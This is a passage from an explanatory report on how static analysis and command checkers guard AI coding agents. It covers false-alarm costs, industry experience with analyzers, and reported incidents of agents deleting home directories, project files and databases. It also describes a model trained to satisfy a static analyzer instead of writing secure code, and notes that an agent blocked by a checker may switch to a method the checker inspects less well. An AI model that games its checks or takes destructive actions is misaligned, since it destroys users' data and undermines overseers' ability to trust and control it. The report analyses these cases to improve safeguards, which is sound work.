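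Feedback from CodeQL gave a smaller but positive result with a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Le and colleagues had the model revise its solutions to the CWEval tasks over five rounds. CodeQL's alerts raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure by 6.7 percentage points, while feedback from a language model that read the source code brought no improvement. The researchers' own method, FALCON, which runs the program on hostile inputs and reports what happens, raised the share by 25.2 points, from 61.34% to 86.55%. CodeQL can't prompt a fix for a flaw it doesn't detect, and it had missed two-thirds of the insecure cases in the separate test on these tasks.

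### Why fewer alerts don't prove that code is safer

Running the scanner again and counting the remaining alerts can be a misleading way to measure success. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues compared four scanner-based methods against no feedback on each of the three models, which gave 12 comparisons. The share of working programs with no alerts rose significantly in all 12, by 12.3 to 48.4 points, but the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek.

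Alerts can disappear without the code becoming more secure. Many of the flagged programs were secure to begin with, so removing the flagged code fixed nothing. In other cases, the model replaced one insecure line with another that no rule covers, or the program had a second flaw that the scanner did not detect. With Steering, between 8.6% and 12.1% of the cases on RiskyPy ended with a working program that no longer triggered the alert but was still insecure.

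Including broken programs in the count makes the result even more misleading. A version of FDSP that used Semgrep cut the share of the smaller Qwen model's programs with a Semgrep alert from 74.0% to 1.4%, but the share of programs that worked also fell, from 72.6% to 46.6%. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a finding that studies that judge security only by static analysis overestimate it by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the programs they count as secure don't work.

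Some comparisons of models still depend on scanners alone. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) asked ten models to write C and C++ programs, then measured the programs' security with Code Shield, CodeQL and Snyk. They gave each model an ordinary instruction and one that stressed security. If the security instruction led to fewer alerts, the model might have written safer code or only avoided the patterns that the scanners recognize.

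The problem can get worse when developers train a model to avoid alerts. Le and colleagues trained two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to write secure code. Half of the reward came from tests of whether the program worked, and half came from a security check. The security check was a static analyzer in one version and FALCON's attacks on the running program in another.

The reward rose steadily in every version. However, the smaller model trained with the static analyzer began to do worse on independent tests while its reward was still rising. At the end of training, 38.75% of its programs worked and were secure, compared with 49.27% for the version trained on FALCON's results. This suggests that the model had learned to satisfy the analyzer rather than to write safer programs.

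Still, when Le and colleagues used the average of the analyzer's score and FALCON's as the reward, the smaller model reached 57.25%, higher than with either score alone. An analyzer's alerts can therefore help in training if something else checks how the program behaves.

### Code inside whole repositories

Most of these tests use short programs or single files, while coding agents usually edit large projects. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more realistic test, built from 105 past changes in which a human developer introduced a vulnerability into a C or C++ project. The agent starts from the project as it stood before the change and receives a description of the feature to add. The projects average 2,845 files.

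The best combination, SWE-agent with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, produced a correct and secure change in 23.8% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues tested for the original vulnerability by running a program that triggers it. They looked for any other flaws the agent had added by comparing Semgrep's alerts before and after the change.

The researchers then examined 120 of the flagged programs by hand. They found that 11.4% were vulnerable, 39.0% were risky under certain conditions, and 49.6% were harmless. Semgrep was therefore right about half the time if the conditionally risky programs count as flawed, and about one time in nine if they don't. The study doesn't measure Semgrep's recall, because nobody searched the unflagged changes for flaws.

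Chen and colleagues tested 2025 models, but insecure changes remain common with newer ones. Le and colleagues ran several 2026 models on the 186 tasks of *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), which also ask agents to edit existing projects. GPT-5.4 met the functional standard on 68.82% of the tasks and the security standard on 20.25%, averaged over three harnesses.

Alerts from everyday work are hard to interpret without such tests. *SWE-chat* (2026) recorded real sessions with coding agents and ran Semgrep on each project before and after every saved change. One rule produced 33% of the new alerts. It flags automated build steps that refer to outside code by a version label, which the code's owner could later move to different code. This risk is real, but it depends on whether the owner is trustworthy, and the alerts are weak evidence of the quality of the agent's own program. Another 13% came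 from a rule about file paths in JavaScript.

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied applications that agents had written almost entirely by themselves. They collected 9,041 applications built with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that creates websites from a description, and examined 200 that were live on the internet. They used language models as auditors because they expected conventional scanners to struggle with such varied software, but one of the two sets of auditing instructions included conventional static tools.

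The auditors produced 11,150 reports. Deng and colleagues merged duplicates and checked the rest, first with another agent and then by hand, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200 applications, 91.0% had at least one vulnerability. In one application, a platform for healthcare providers, an access control failure exposed a large amount of customer information.

The most common problems were broken access control, injection and faulty authentication (checking who a user is). Scanners did badly on missing permission checks in human-written software, so they would probably miss many of the access-control flaws in these applications too.

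## What do false alarms cost, and when do developers keep using an analyzer?

Most of the commands a coding agent runs are harmless, so a checker that rarely makes a mistake can still be wrong about most of the commands it blocks. In Liu and colleagues' main test, full CARE caught 75.91% of the dangerous commands and blocked 0.91% of the harmless ones. They apply these rates to an agent that runs 10,000 commands, 1% of them dangerous. CARE would stop about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands and block about 90 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 46% of its blocks would be correct.

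If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 commands include 10 dangerous ones, and CARE still blocks about 91 harmless ones. About 8% of its blocks are then correct. The table applies the same arithmetic to the static version of CARE, at its default threshold and at a more sensitive one, with 10,000 commands per row.

| Version of CARE | Dangerous commands | Stopped | Missed | Harmless commands blocked | Blocks that are correct |
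|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 in 100 | 76 | 24 | 90 | 46% |
| Full | 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 91 | 8% |
| Static, default threshold (0.15) | 1 in 100 | 76 | 24 | 180 | 30% |
| Static, lower threshold (0.10) | 1 in 100 | 97 | 3 | 2,287 | 4% |

With the lower threshold, the static version stops 21 more dangerous commands but blocks about 2,100 more harmless ones, or roughly 100 for each additional dangerous command stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time each false block wastes. If the agent just retries and loses a few seconds, 100 false blocks waste several minutes, which is minor compared with losing a production database. If a person has to spend a minute on each one, 100 false blocks take more than an hour and a half, which is a bigger loss than many dangerous commands would cause.

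The 1% figure is only an illustration. Liu and colleagues say public collections of commands can't show how often dangerous ones occur in real use. At full CARE's error rates, half of the blocks would be correct if about 1.2% of commands were dangerous, and nine in ten would be correct only if almost 10% were.

The false-positive rate is also uncertain. Full CARE's 0.91% comes from blocking three of 329 harmless commands, so the true rate could be between about 0.3% and 2.6% from sampling error alone. On the unfamiliar collections, its rate was between 8.13% and 13.04%, or roughly 800 to 1,300 harmless commands blocked in every 10,000.

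Even a 0.91% rate would be noticeable in a long session. An agent that runs 300 harmless commands would have about three of them blocked on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false block would be 94%.

### Why developers give up on warnings

Software companies had years of experience with false alarms from static analysis before coding agents existed. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Brittany Johnson, Yoonki Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers who had used such tools: 16 professionals at a large company and four graduate students with industry experience. The researchers also watched most of them use an analyzer, usually FindBugs, which looks for bugs in Java programs.

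All 20 thought that static analysis was useful, but most had complaints about the tools:

| Subject of complaint | Developers, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 19 |
| Configuring the tool | 17 |
| Fitting the tool into their work | 15 |
| The output, including false alarms and the number of warnings | 14 |
| Sharing settings and results with a team | 9 |

Developers also had trouble with how tools presented their results, and some said they would mind false alarms less if the presentation were better. One couldn't tell from a warning about an exception (a way for a program to signal an error) why the code was bad or what to write instead. Many wanted the tool to suggest a fix, preferably with a preview of the change.

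Developers also wanted to suppress individual warnings. The tools often let them turn off a whole type of warning, but one developer was afraid of forgetting to turn it back on. Another wanted to record a more precise judgement, for example that a warning was harmless now but might matter if the program changed.

Workflow complaints were often about small interruptions. FindBugs showed its full list of warnings in a separate view, and several developers found switching back and forth painful. One said of such tools, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it."

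The study was small and left out people who had never tried an analyzer, but Google had similar problems on a much larger scale.

### Google's three failed attempts

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes how a small team tried three times to make FindBugs part of engineers' normal work.

In 2006, a team at Google ran FindBugs every night on all of the company's Java code and put the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard because it was outside their usual workflow. Engineers also had trouble telling new warnings from old ones.

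The team then checked new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. Many of the warnings were correct, but the bugs they found weren't important enough to fix.

In its third attempt, the team posted warnings as comments on proposed code changes. Each developer could hide warnings, so people working on the same change could see different results. Developers also lost confidence in the tool because of false alarms. Google dropped the tool in 2011, when the company replaced its code-review software.

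### Two standards for two kinds of warning

Google had more success when it held its analyzers to strict standards. The strictest standard applies to checks built into the compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable form. A failed check stops the build, so these checks must never flag correct code. The errors they report must also be easy to understand and fix.

Before turning on a new compiler check, Google's engineers run it on the company's entire codebase and fix every existing case, so a developer who later gets the error has usually just caused it. The check produces an error rather than a warning because developers ignored compiler warnings.

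In a survey, developers called 74% of the problems caught by the compiler "real problems", compared with 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. According to the article, testing and review had probably already caught the more serious mistakes in that code.

Google allows up to 10% of the warnings shown during code review to be "effective false positives", which are warnings that lead to no useful action by the developer, even if they are correct. An incorrect warning doesn't count as one if the developer improves the code in response.

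One check shows why Google uses this definition. It warned developers when they passed too many values to a function that fills in a text template. About once a week, someone complained that the check had miscounted. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the developers had used others. The team rewrote the message to explain this, and the complaints stopped.

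Google runs these checks on Tricorder, a program-analysis platform that shows warnings inside the company's code-review tool. Each warning has a "Please fix" button for reviewers and a "Not useful" button for anyone who dislikes the warning. If an analyzer's ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks rises above 10%, the Tricorder team turns the analyzer off until its developers improve it.

By January 2018, Tricorder was analyzing about 50,000 code-review changes a day with 146 analyzers. Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, developers applied about 3,000 automatic fixes, and the analyzers received 250 "Not useful" clicks. Most of the analyses were simple, and Google had no system for analyzing whole programs on this scale. The strict limit on false alarms probably left many serious flaws unreported.

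### The same warnings at a better time

Facebook had a similar experience with Infer, a more advanced analyzer that can follow a bug through several functions and files. At first, Infer ran overnight on the company's Android app. The team selected 20 to 30 warnings and assigned them to the developers most likely to be able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20% were false alarms.

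The team then ran Infer on each proposed change and posted its warnings during code review. Developers fixed more than 70% of these warnings, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed.

Facebook's developers explained that a warning from the night before forced them to stop what they were doing and remember a different piece of code. It could also reach someone who no longer worked on that code. A warning during code review reached a developer who was already thinking about the change and had usually caused the problem. The analyzer had to be quick to give warnings during review, so Facebook aimed for results within 15 to 20 minutes.

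Facebook kept using Infer even though its developers left almost 30% of the warnings unfixed, so these results don't support a universal limit of 10%. For security problems, Facebook accepted even more false alarms, because a missed flaw could expose users' private data. It sent some of these warnings to security engineers first, so other developers didn't have to sort them.

### When a company requires the checks

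Some developers keep checking an analyzer's warnings even though most are false. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies one such case in the advertising division of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Tencent's analyzer scans every change before it can be merged into the main code, and a developer must review every alarm. If the developer judges an alarm false, a second reviewer checks it.

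Researchers collected 433 alarms about three common types of bug, and 328 of them (76%) were false. The sample left out many other false alarms because some of the code was missing, and with those included, more than 90% were false. Tencent accepts this rate because it would rather check many false alarms than miss a bug.

Each round of review takes about ten minutes, according to interviews with five employees. If every false alarm in the collection took two rounds and every real bug took one, the reviewers spent about 127 hours to confirm 105 bugs, or more than an hour per bug. If 90% of the alarms were false, each confirmed bug would take about three hours.

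Other companies report much lower false-positive rates. Sonar, which sells the analyzer SonarQube, received user feedback on more than 137 million warnings in 2025 and says that 3.2% were false positives. Sonar is reporting on its own product, and its figure covers only warnings that users chose to give feedback on. Sonar's and Tencent's tools may also look for different problems. Tencent's figure covers bugs such as division by zero, where a reviewer may have to trace how a value reached the flagged line.

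Both companies measure the share of warnings that are wrong, not the share of harmless code that gets a warning. If 1% of commands were harmful, 54% of the commands full CARE blocked would be harmless. To lower that share to 10%, CARE would have to block only about 0.09% of harmless commands, a tenth of the rate in its main test.

### What changes when an agent gets the warning

Companies limit false alarms mainly because people tire of them and stop paying attention. An agent doesn't lose patience this way, so a higher rate of false alarms is acceptable in a checker that blocks its commands. An agent can also read a long explanation each time without leaving its work, which addresses some of the complaints that Johnson and colleagues heard.

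A false block still slows the agent down. In Liu and colleagues' test with everyday tasks, the agent needed 1.69 turns per task without a guard, 1.70 with full CARE, and 2.86 with Granite Guardian, the model that blocked almost half of all safe commands.

Letting the agent try again doesn't always help, because the guard may refuse the next command too. When the agent had one attempt at each of the 300 tasks, Granite Guardian refused 131 commands. With up to five turns per task, it refused 529. The extra turns raised the share of completed tasks from 37% to 49%, but without a guard the agent completed 65%.

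A refusal can also lead the agent to try a different method. This is useful if the new method is safer, such as moving files to a temporary folder instead of deleting them. But the agent may choose a method that the checker can't analyze as well, such as a short program that does the same job. A false alarm can therefore lead the agent to replace a harmless command with one that is harder to inspect.

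The person using the agent may still lose patience. If the checker blocks a command, the user might only notice that the work is slower. If it requires approval instead, every false alarm interrupts the user, which causes the same fatigue that companies found with ordinary analyzers. A user who blames the checker for failed tasks can switch it off.

### Why an agent's fixes are a poor measure of a rule

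Companies often judge an analyzer's rules by how developers respond to the warnings. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, explains that researchers usually measure precision and recall, but a company can't measure these on its own code because it doesn't know where all the bugs are. Companies more often measure the fix rate, or how often a warning leads to a code change during the same review. If developers often ignore a rule, it probably produces false alarms or gives advice they can't use.

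A high fix rate is much weaker evidence if an agent makes the fixes. In tests by Lunghi and colleagues, the models nearly always complied with a Semgrep rule that flagged a network setting the task required. The rule would have a 95% fix rate, even though every fix removed something the application needed.

Google's "Not useful" button would have the same problem. An agent that accepts every warning would never click it, so a bad rule would stay on. The damage might also go unnoticed for a while, because an application with the wrong network address can start normally and fail only after deployment.

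Lunghi and colleagues suggest letting a model respond to a warning by either fixing the flagged code or using the specification to explain why the code is necessary. The explanation could give developers something like a "Not useful" click to review, but the researchers haven't tested this approach. It would also rely on the model to judge when a warning is wrong.

### Letting a model sort the alarms

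Another way to reduce false alarms is to have a language model check each alarm before it reaches a person or an agent. Du and colleagues tested this on the 433 alarms from Tencent. In the simplest version, they gave a model the alarm and the code and asked whether the bug was real.

The best method tested, LLM4PFA, combines a model with static analysis. Suppose an analyzer warns that `total / count` might divide by zero, but an earlier line stops the function if `count` is zero. The static analysis collects the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the division. The model then checks whether they can all hold while `count` is zero, looking up other parts of the code if necessary. If they can't, LLM4PFA dismisses the alarm.

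| Model | Simple question: real bugs kept | Simple question: false alarms removed | LLM4PFA: real bugs kept | LLM4PFA: false alarms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 45% | 75% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 26% | 88% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 62% | 52% | 79% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 29% | 86% | 95% |

LLM4PFA did better than the simple question with every model, but it still dismissed between 12% and 25% of the real bugs. These models are all much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

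With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA would leave reviewers with about 112 alarms instead of 433. On the same assumptions as before, their work would fall from 127 hours to 22, but they would never see 13 of the 105 real bugs. This saves about eight hours for each bug missed, which might be reasonable for bugs that only crash a page but not for flaws that expose customer records.

Across the methods that Du and colleagues timed, using a model to check an alarm took between 2 and 110 seconds and cost at most 12 cents. They suggest that a model could replace at least one of Tencent's two rounds of review. If a person still checked every alarm that the model dismissed, the company could recover most of the bugs that the model missed, but it would save much less time.

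### Scores that hide lost bugs

Accuracy alone can make a poor method of sorting alarms look good. Du and colleagues also tested LineVul, an older machine-learning system, which labeled every alarm false. Its accuracy was 76% because 76% of the alarms were false, but it found none of the real bugs.

A method can also score well by keeping every warning. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) discusses a test in which about 85% of the warnings were worth acting on. On that test, such a method would have a precision of 85% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 92%, but it would remove no false alarms. The paper recommends also reporting how many false alarms a method removes.

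### Letting an analyzer make the final decision

Showing that an alarm is false is harder than showing that it is real. Finding one way to trigger the error confirms a bug, but dismissing the alarm requires ruling out every way to trigger it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's explanation can't rule them all out, however convincing it seems.

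Their example comes from an Android sound driver, the software that controls a phone's audio hardware. The driver receives a number from another program, rejects it if it is above 16, and uses it to decide how many values to write into a list with 16 places. But it checks the number in a 64-bit form and then stores it in a 32-bit form, which has room for fewer digits. The number −4,294,967,279 passes the check because it is below 16, but it becomes 17 when the driver shortens it, so the driver writes past the end of the list. The code looks safe, and both human reviewers and a model-based filter had dismissed the warning about it.

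Li, Zhou and colleagues built a system called EVIDENT that uses a model but leaves the decision to a static analyzer:

1. The model reads the warning and writes a small C program that sets up the flagged code, so that the analyzer doesn't have to examine the whole operating system.
2. EVIDENT checks that the model hasn't restricted the inputs. In the sound driver, for example, the model might assume that the number is always between 0 and 16, which would hide the bug.
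3. EVIDENT also checks that the small program can still reach the flagged line and doesn't skip steps that the original analyzer reported. If a check fails, the model can try to repair the program.
4. A sound analyzer called Eva examines the small program. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva rules out the error. If Eva is unsure or runs out of time, the warning stays.

A test of EVIDENT used 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 false alarms and kept all 40 bugs. This left 98 warnings for a developer to check and raised the share that were real bugs from 20% to 41%. With three other models, it removed between 78 and 98 false alarms and again kept every bug.

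When GPT-5.5 made the final decision in other systems, it dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. Those systems were still 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall than EVIDENT, because they removed more of the false alarms. A company that chose by accuracy would therefore pick a system that dismissed more than a quarter of the bugs.

EVIDENT doesn't guarantee that a dismissed warning is false. Eva is sound for the small program, but the checks can't prove that the small program preserves every way of triggering the original bug. EVIDENT lost none of the 40 bugs in the test, but with a sample that small, the true share of lost bugs could be as high as about 7%.

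CARE's model reviewer can release a command that the static rules flagged, a weakness that EVIDENT avoids. The reviewer often released such commands in the test with attack prompts.

EVIDENT's approach would be hard to use on every shell command, partly because it is slow. With GPT-5.5, each warning cost about 50 cents in model usage and took about ten minutes on average, mostly for the static analysis. A developer could wait that long for a scan at the end of a task, but not before every command an agent runs.

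## What can a check not know before execution?

Even with about ten minutes per warning, EVIDENT couldn't rule out every false alarm. A better analyzer would rule out more, but a theorem from 1951 shows that no analyzer can give the right answer for every program. In everyday use, a command checker more often fails because it lacks a fact, such as the value of a variable or the contents of a script.

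### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can correctly answer a question about what programs do when they run for every possible program. The only exceptions are trivial questions, which have the same answer for all programs. This result, known as Rice's theorem, means that no algorithm can always determine whether a program will ever delete `thesis.txt`. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether a file contains the word `delete`, which a simple text search can answer.

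The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can solve it for every program and input. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it stops and stopping otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the algorithm can't exist.

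Now suppose that somebody has a perfect checker for the question "does this program delete `thesis.txt`?" They could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program P and its input.
2. Write a new program that first runs P in a simulation, where P can't touch any real files, and then deletes `thesis.txt`.
3. Give the new program to the checker, which reads it without running it.

The new program reaches the deletion exactly when P stops, so a perfect checker could be used to determine whether P stops. No algorithm can determine this for every P, so a perfect checker can't exist. The same argument holds if step 2 causes a crash or leaks a password instead of deleting a file. Rice's theorem itself covers the results that a program computes, but this construction extends the limit to actions such as deleting a file.

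An analyzer that takes any program as input must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer, and its designer can choose which. Johnson's lint missed some functions that never ran, while Eva, the sound analyzer inside EVIDENT, raises false alarms. Claude Code asks a person when it can't fully parse a command, which amounts to giving no answer.

### Why many cases are still easy

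The theorem doesn't rule out an analyzer that is right about every program people write and fails only on strange ones. The proof depends on a program that contains another, arbitrary program, which might loop forever. The command `rm notes.txt` contains no such program, so a checker can work out its effect without predicting whether anything stops.

An analyzer can also replace a hard question with an easier one. If a program contains no operation that deletes files or starts other programs, it can't delete `thesis.txt`, however complicated its loops are. This test wrongly flags programs that contain a deletion they never reach, but doesn't miss any that delete the file. Language designers can help by leaving out features that make programs hard to analyze.

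A real computer has finite memory, so in principle an analyzer could solve the halting problem for it by checking every possible state of the machine. But a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has more than 2 to the power of 100 billion states, so nobody can use this method on ordinary software.

Some serious accidents are easy cases. In December 2025, a user reported that Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a Mac. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's own diagnosis, based on the user's log, which identified this command:

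`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three names are project folders, and the last, `~/`, is the user's home directory. According to Docker, the user lost documents, family photos and the store of saved passwords, and losing the password store also stopped Claude Code from logging in to its service. If the diagnosis is right, a simple text rule against recursive deletion of `~/` would have stopped the command. A checker that replaced `~` with the full path and compared it with a list of protected folders would also have stopped it.

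### Values that appear only at run time

An agent might write `cp notes.txt "$TARGET"`, which copies a file to the path stored in the variable `TARGET`. The command does no harm if that path is an empty folder, but it overwrites the file if one already exists there. The harness can look up `TARGET` before execution if the variable already has its value, but not if an earlier part of the same command will set it to, say, a reply from a website.

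A missing value caused one of the worst losses on record. In July 2026, a user at the Mythic Society, a heritage organization in Bengaluru, asked Claude Code to clear an application's cache. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog's account based on the user's bug report, gives the full command. It searched one folder for cache directories and started a second shell to empty each of them with `rm -rf "$1"/*`. The deletion then went wrong as follows:

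1. The agent meant the second shell to replace `$1` with the name of a cache directory.
2. It put the instruction for the second shell in double quotes, so the first shell replaced `$1` before the second one started.
3. In the first shell, `$1` had no value, so the second shell received `rm -rf ""/*`.
4. That means the same as `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything the account has permission to delete.

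The deletion also reached the computer's Windows drives, which were connected to the Linux system as folders. The society lost about 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some heritage sites. Parts of the blog's technical explanation are unreliable. For example, it partly attributes the loss to administrator rights, but the command ran the deletion under the web server's account, which normally has few rights.

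A filter that blocks every `rm -rf` would have stopped this command, but it would also have blocked many ordinary cleanup commands. A checker that only looked up the paths in the text would have found `/var/www/pawtucket/app/tmp`, the folder the user wanted cleaned. To find the mistake, a checker had to apply the shell's quoting rules and work out that the first shell would fill in `$1`. It could do this before execution because the harness starts the first shell and can establish that `$1` is empty. The CyberSec Guru recommends checking commands after this kind of substitution.

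When a variable's value isn't available before execution, a checker can require a safer form of the command. In bash, `rm -r "${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*` stops with an error if `BUILD_DIR` is empty. A checker could reject any recursive deletion whose path starts with a variable unless the agent writes it this way, and it could apply that rule from the command's text alone. This form would have stopped the Mythic Society command in the first shell, but it doesn't protect against a variable that holds the wrong folder.

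A value can also change as it passes from one program to another. Gizmochina (2026) reports that a user asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to remove folders of temporary Python files. The PowerShell script passed the deletion to `cmd.exe`, an older Windows shell. It used a backslash to mark quotation marks as part of the text, but a backslash doesn't do that in PowerShell. The path was cut to a single `\`, which means the top of the current drive in Windows, so the script deleted the contents of the user's F: drive.

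A text rule could have flagged the script for its silent, recursive deletion, but it would also have flagged a correct version. To resolve the path, a checker would have needed the quoting rules of both shells. Checking between the two shells would have been much easier, since the bare `\` was already there, but a harness normally inspects only the first command.

### A short command that starts a long script

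Developers often let an agent run `npm test` without asking. The command runs whatever the project's settings file lists under "test". The same command might test a calculator with a few sums in one project and run a script that first empties a database in another. The agent can also change the script between runs.

The natural remedy is to read the script too. If the agent asks to run `python3 cleanup.py`, the harness can open `cleanup.py` and pass it to a Python analyzer. Wang and colleagues' AgentSpec analyzes programs this way and caught most of the risky ones in its test, but we can't tell from the test how many ordinary scripts such a check would block.

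A checker often can't judge a script from its file alone, because the script can import other files, start programs in other languages or download its instructions. The checker must follow each of these or treat the script as unknown, but treating every such script as unknown would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. The file can also change after the check, for instance if a second agent is editing the same project. The harness can guard against this by running the exact copy it checked, along with the checked copies of any files the script imports.

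Static analysis should be able to catch some mistakes inside scripts. In 2026, a developer lost a 700 GB home directory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. 0dev's *Claude Downgrade Bug Deletes Developer's 700GB Home Directory*, a brief summary, explains that Claude's cleanup script used the same variable name for the test and for the cleanup, so it deleted the home directory instead of the temporary folder. If the script set both values, a data-flow analysis could have traced which one the variable held when the deletion ran. If one came from outside the script, the analyzer would have had to look it up or return no verdict. In both cases, a check on only the command that started the script would have missed the problem.

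### Links that lead somewhere else

A link is an entry in a folder that points to another place on the disk. Suppose `build/latest` is a link to `~/photos`. The command `rm build/latest/*` seems to clear part of a build folder, but it deletes the photos. A checker can detect this by asking the operating system where the link leads. Liu and colleagues describe how CARE does this: it follows links in the paths that a command names, up to a fixed number of steps.

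Links deeper inside a folder are harder to handle, and they caused the loss of about 48,000 files in September 2026. The fullest account is *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026). A developer asked Claude Code to update a second copy of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy first.

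The old copy contained 614 directory junctions, a type of Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder. The script followed these links into the working project and deleted the files there instead of deleting the links. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 were in the old copy, and the developer attributed the other 48,218 (87%) to the working project. The script also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server.

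A check on the text of the command could hardly have prevented this, because the deletion was inside a script. Resolving the path of the mirror wouldn't have helped either, since the agent had chosen the right folder. A checker would have had to read the script, recognize that it deleted everything below that folder, search the folder for links and find out where they led. All of this information was on the disk before the script ran. The checker would also have had to determine whether the script followed links, because not all deletion programs do. The standard Linux command `rm -r`, for example, removes a link inside a folder but not the link's target.

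The evidence comes from the developer. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the original Reddit post has since disappeared, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the number of lost files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same cause but relies on TechRadar's article. The mechanism is at least plausible, since a script that treats junctions as ordinary folders would behave this way.

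Links can also change between the check and the deletion. A checker might confirm that `build/latest` leads to a temporary folder just before another program points it at the photos. Liu and colleagues state that CARE doesn't replace protections against this, which have to act when the operating system opens or deletes the file.

### Harm spread over several steps

A sequence of commands can be unreasonable even when each command is reasonable on its own. Suppose an agent tidies a project by moving a report into the build folder (`mv report.docx build/`). Twenty commands later, it deletes that folder to start a fresh build (`rm -r build`). Both commands are routine, but together they destroy the only copy of the report.

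CARE judges each command without any memory of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues say its scope excludes harm spread across a session, such as when an agent downloads a file, makes it executable and then runs it, or leaks data a little at a time. CARE may still catch a step that looks dangerous on its own, but its published recall covers single commands, not sequences.

A checker could instead treat all the commands in a session as one program and add each new command to it. In the example with the report, it would record that `report.docx` existed before the session and is now in `build`. When the agent asked to delete `build`, the checker could refuse, or ask the user, because the folder contained a file the agent hadn't created. Monperrus's rule against piping a download straight into a shell doesn't stop the agent from saving the script and running it with a second command. A checker that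 tracked the session could mark the file as downloaded and block the second command until somebody had reviewed the file.

Some checkers already consider commands together when they appear on a single line. Claude Code, for instance, asks for approval when a command changes folder and then runs `git`, although it would allow each part separately. Analyzing a whole session is harder because the agent chooses each command after reading the output of the last one, so the checker never has the complete program. With only the commands so far and the one the agent now proposes, it can block the last step of a harmful sequence but can't warn the agent before the first. And if any earlier command ran a script that the checker couldn't analyze, its record of the files may be wrong, so it has to examine the disk again.

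A checker also can't trace data through the model itself. In an ordinary program, data moves through variables and files that an analyzer can trace. An agent can read a password with one command, keep it in its context and type it into another command much later, with no variable connecting the two. The checker can search later commands for the exact password, but this fails if the agent writes it in a different form. More cautiously, the checker could treat everything the agent writes after reading the password as possibly secret, but this would cause false alarms for the rest of the session.

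Liu and colleagues cite MAGE, a separate 2026 system that keeps a "shadow memory" of an agent's work to guard against threats that develop over a long task.

### Facts stored outside the command

The effect of a command can depend on the state of what it acts on. `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to the last version saved in its history. This loses nothing if the developer has saved all their changes to the history, but it destroys any changes they haven't saved there. yurukusa's blog post *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* describes three unconnected reports from April and May 2026 in which Claude Code destroyed unsaved work with `git` commands.

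Such reports can be wrong about the cause. One developer who blamed Claude Code for repeatedly resetting a project later traced the resets to a tool of their own. But the danger is real, and a checker can reduce it by running `git status`, which lists uncommitted changes without altering anything, and blocking the reset only if there are some. This is no longer purely an analysis of the command, but it is quick and raises far fewer false alarms than banning `git reset --hard`.

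A remote service is harder to examine. The command `aws s3 rm s3://acme-data --recursive` deletes everything in one area of Amazon's cloud storage. That area might hold old test results or a company's only customer records, and the service might or might not keep earlier versions of deleted files. The checker could query the service, but it would need its own credentials and a separate method for every service. Even then, the response might not reveal all the damage a command could do. To predict the full damage in the PocketOS accident, a checker would have needed to find that the backup was on the same volume as the database.

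The loss of records at Replit in July 2025 also involved a live database. A text rule can flag an explicit instruction to delete a table. But if the agent runs a project's routine command for updating the database's structure, the text may look harmless, and the checker would have to determine what the update would do to the existing records. Resolving file paths doesn't help in either case, because the data isn't in the developer's folders. The risk depends on whether the database address leads to a test copy or to the live database, and a checker can distinguish them only if somebody has listed which addresses are live.

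### The same command with a different intention

Analyzing a command and the files it affects cannot show whether the user wanted the result. Suppose a user has copied their 2019 photos to an external drive and asks the agent to delete the originals. The agent runs `rm -r ~/photos/2019`, as the user wanted. Another user asks the agent to free up some disk space, and it runs the same command on the only copies of photos that user wanted to keep. The command, path and folder contents could be identical in both cases.

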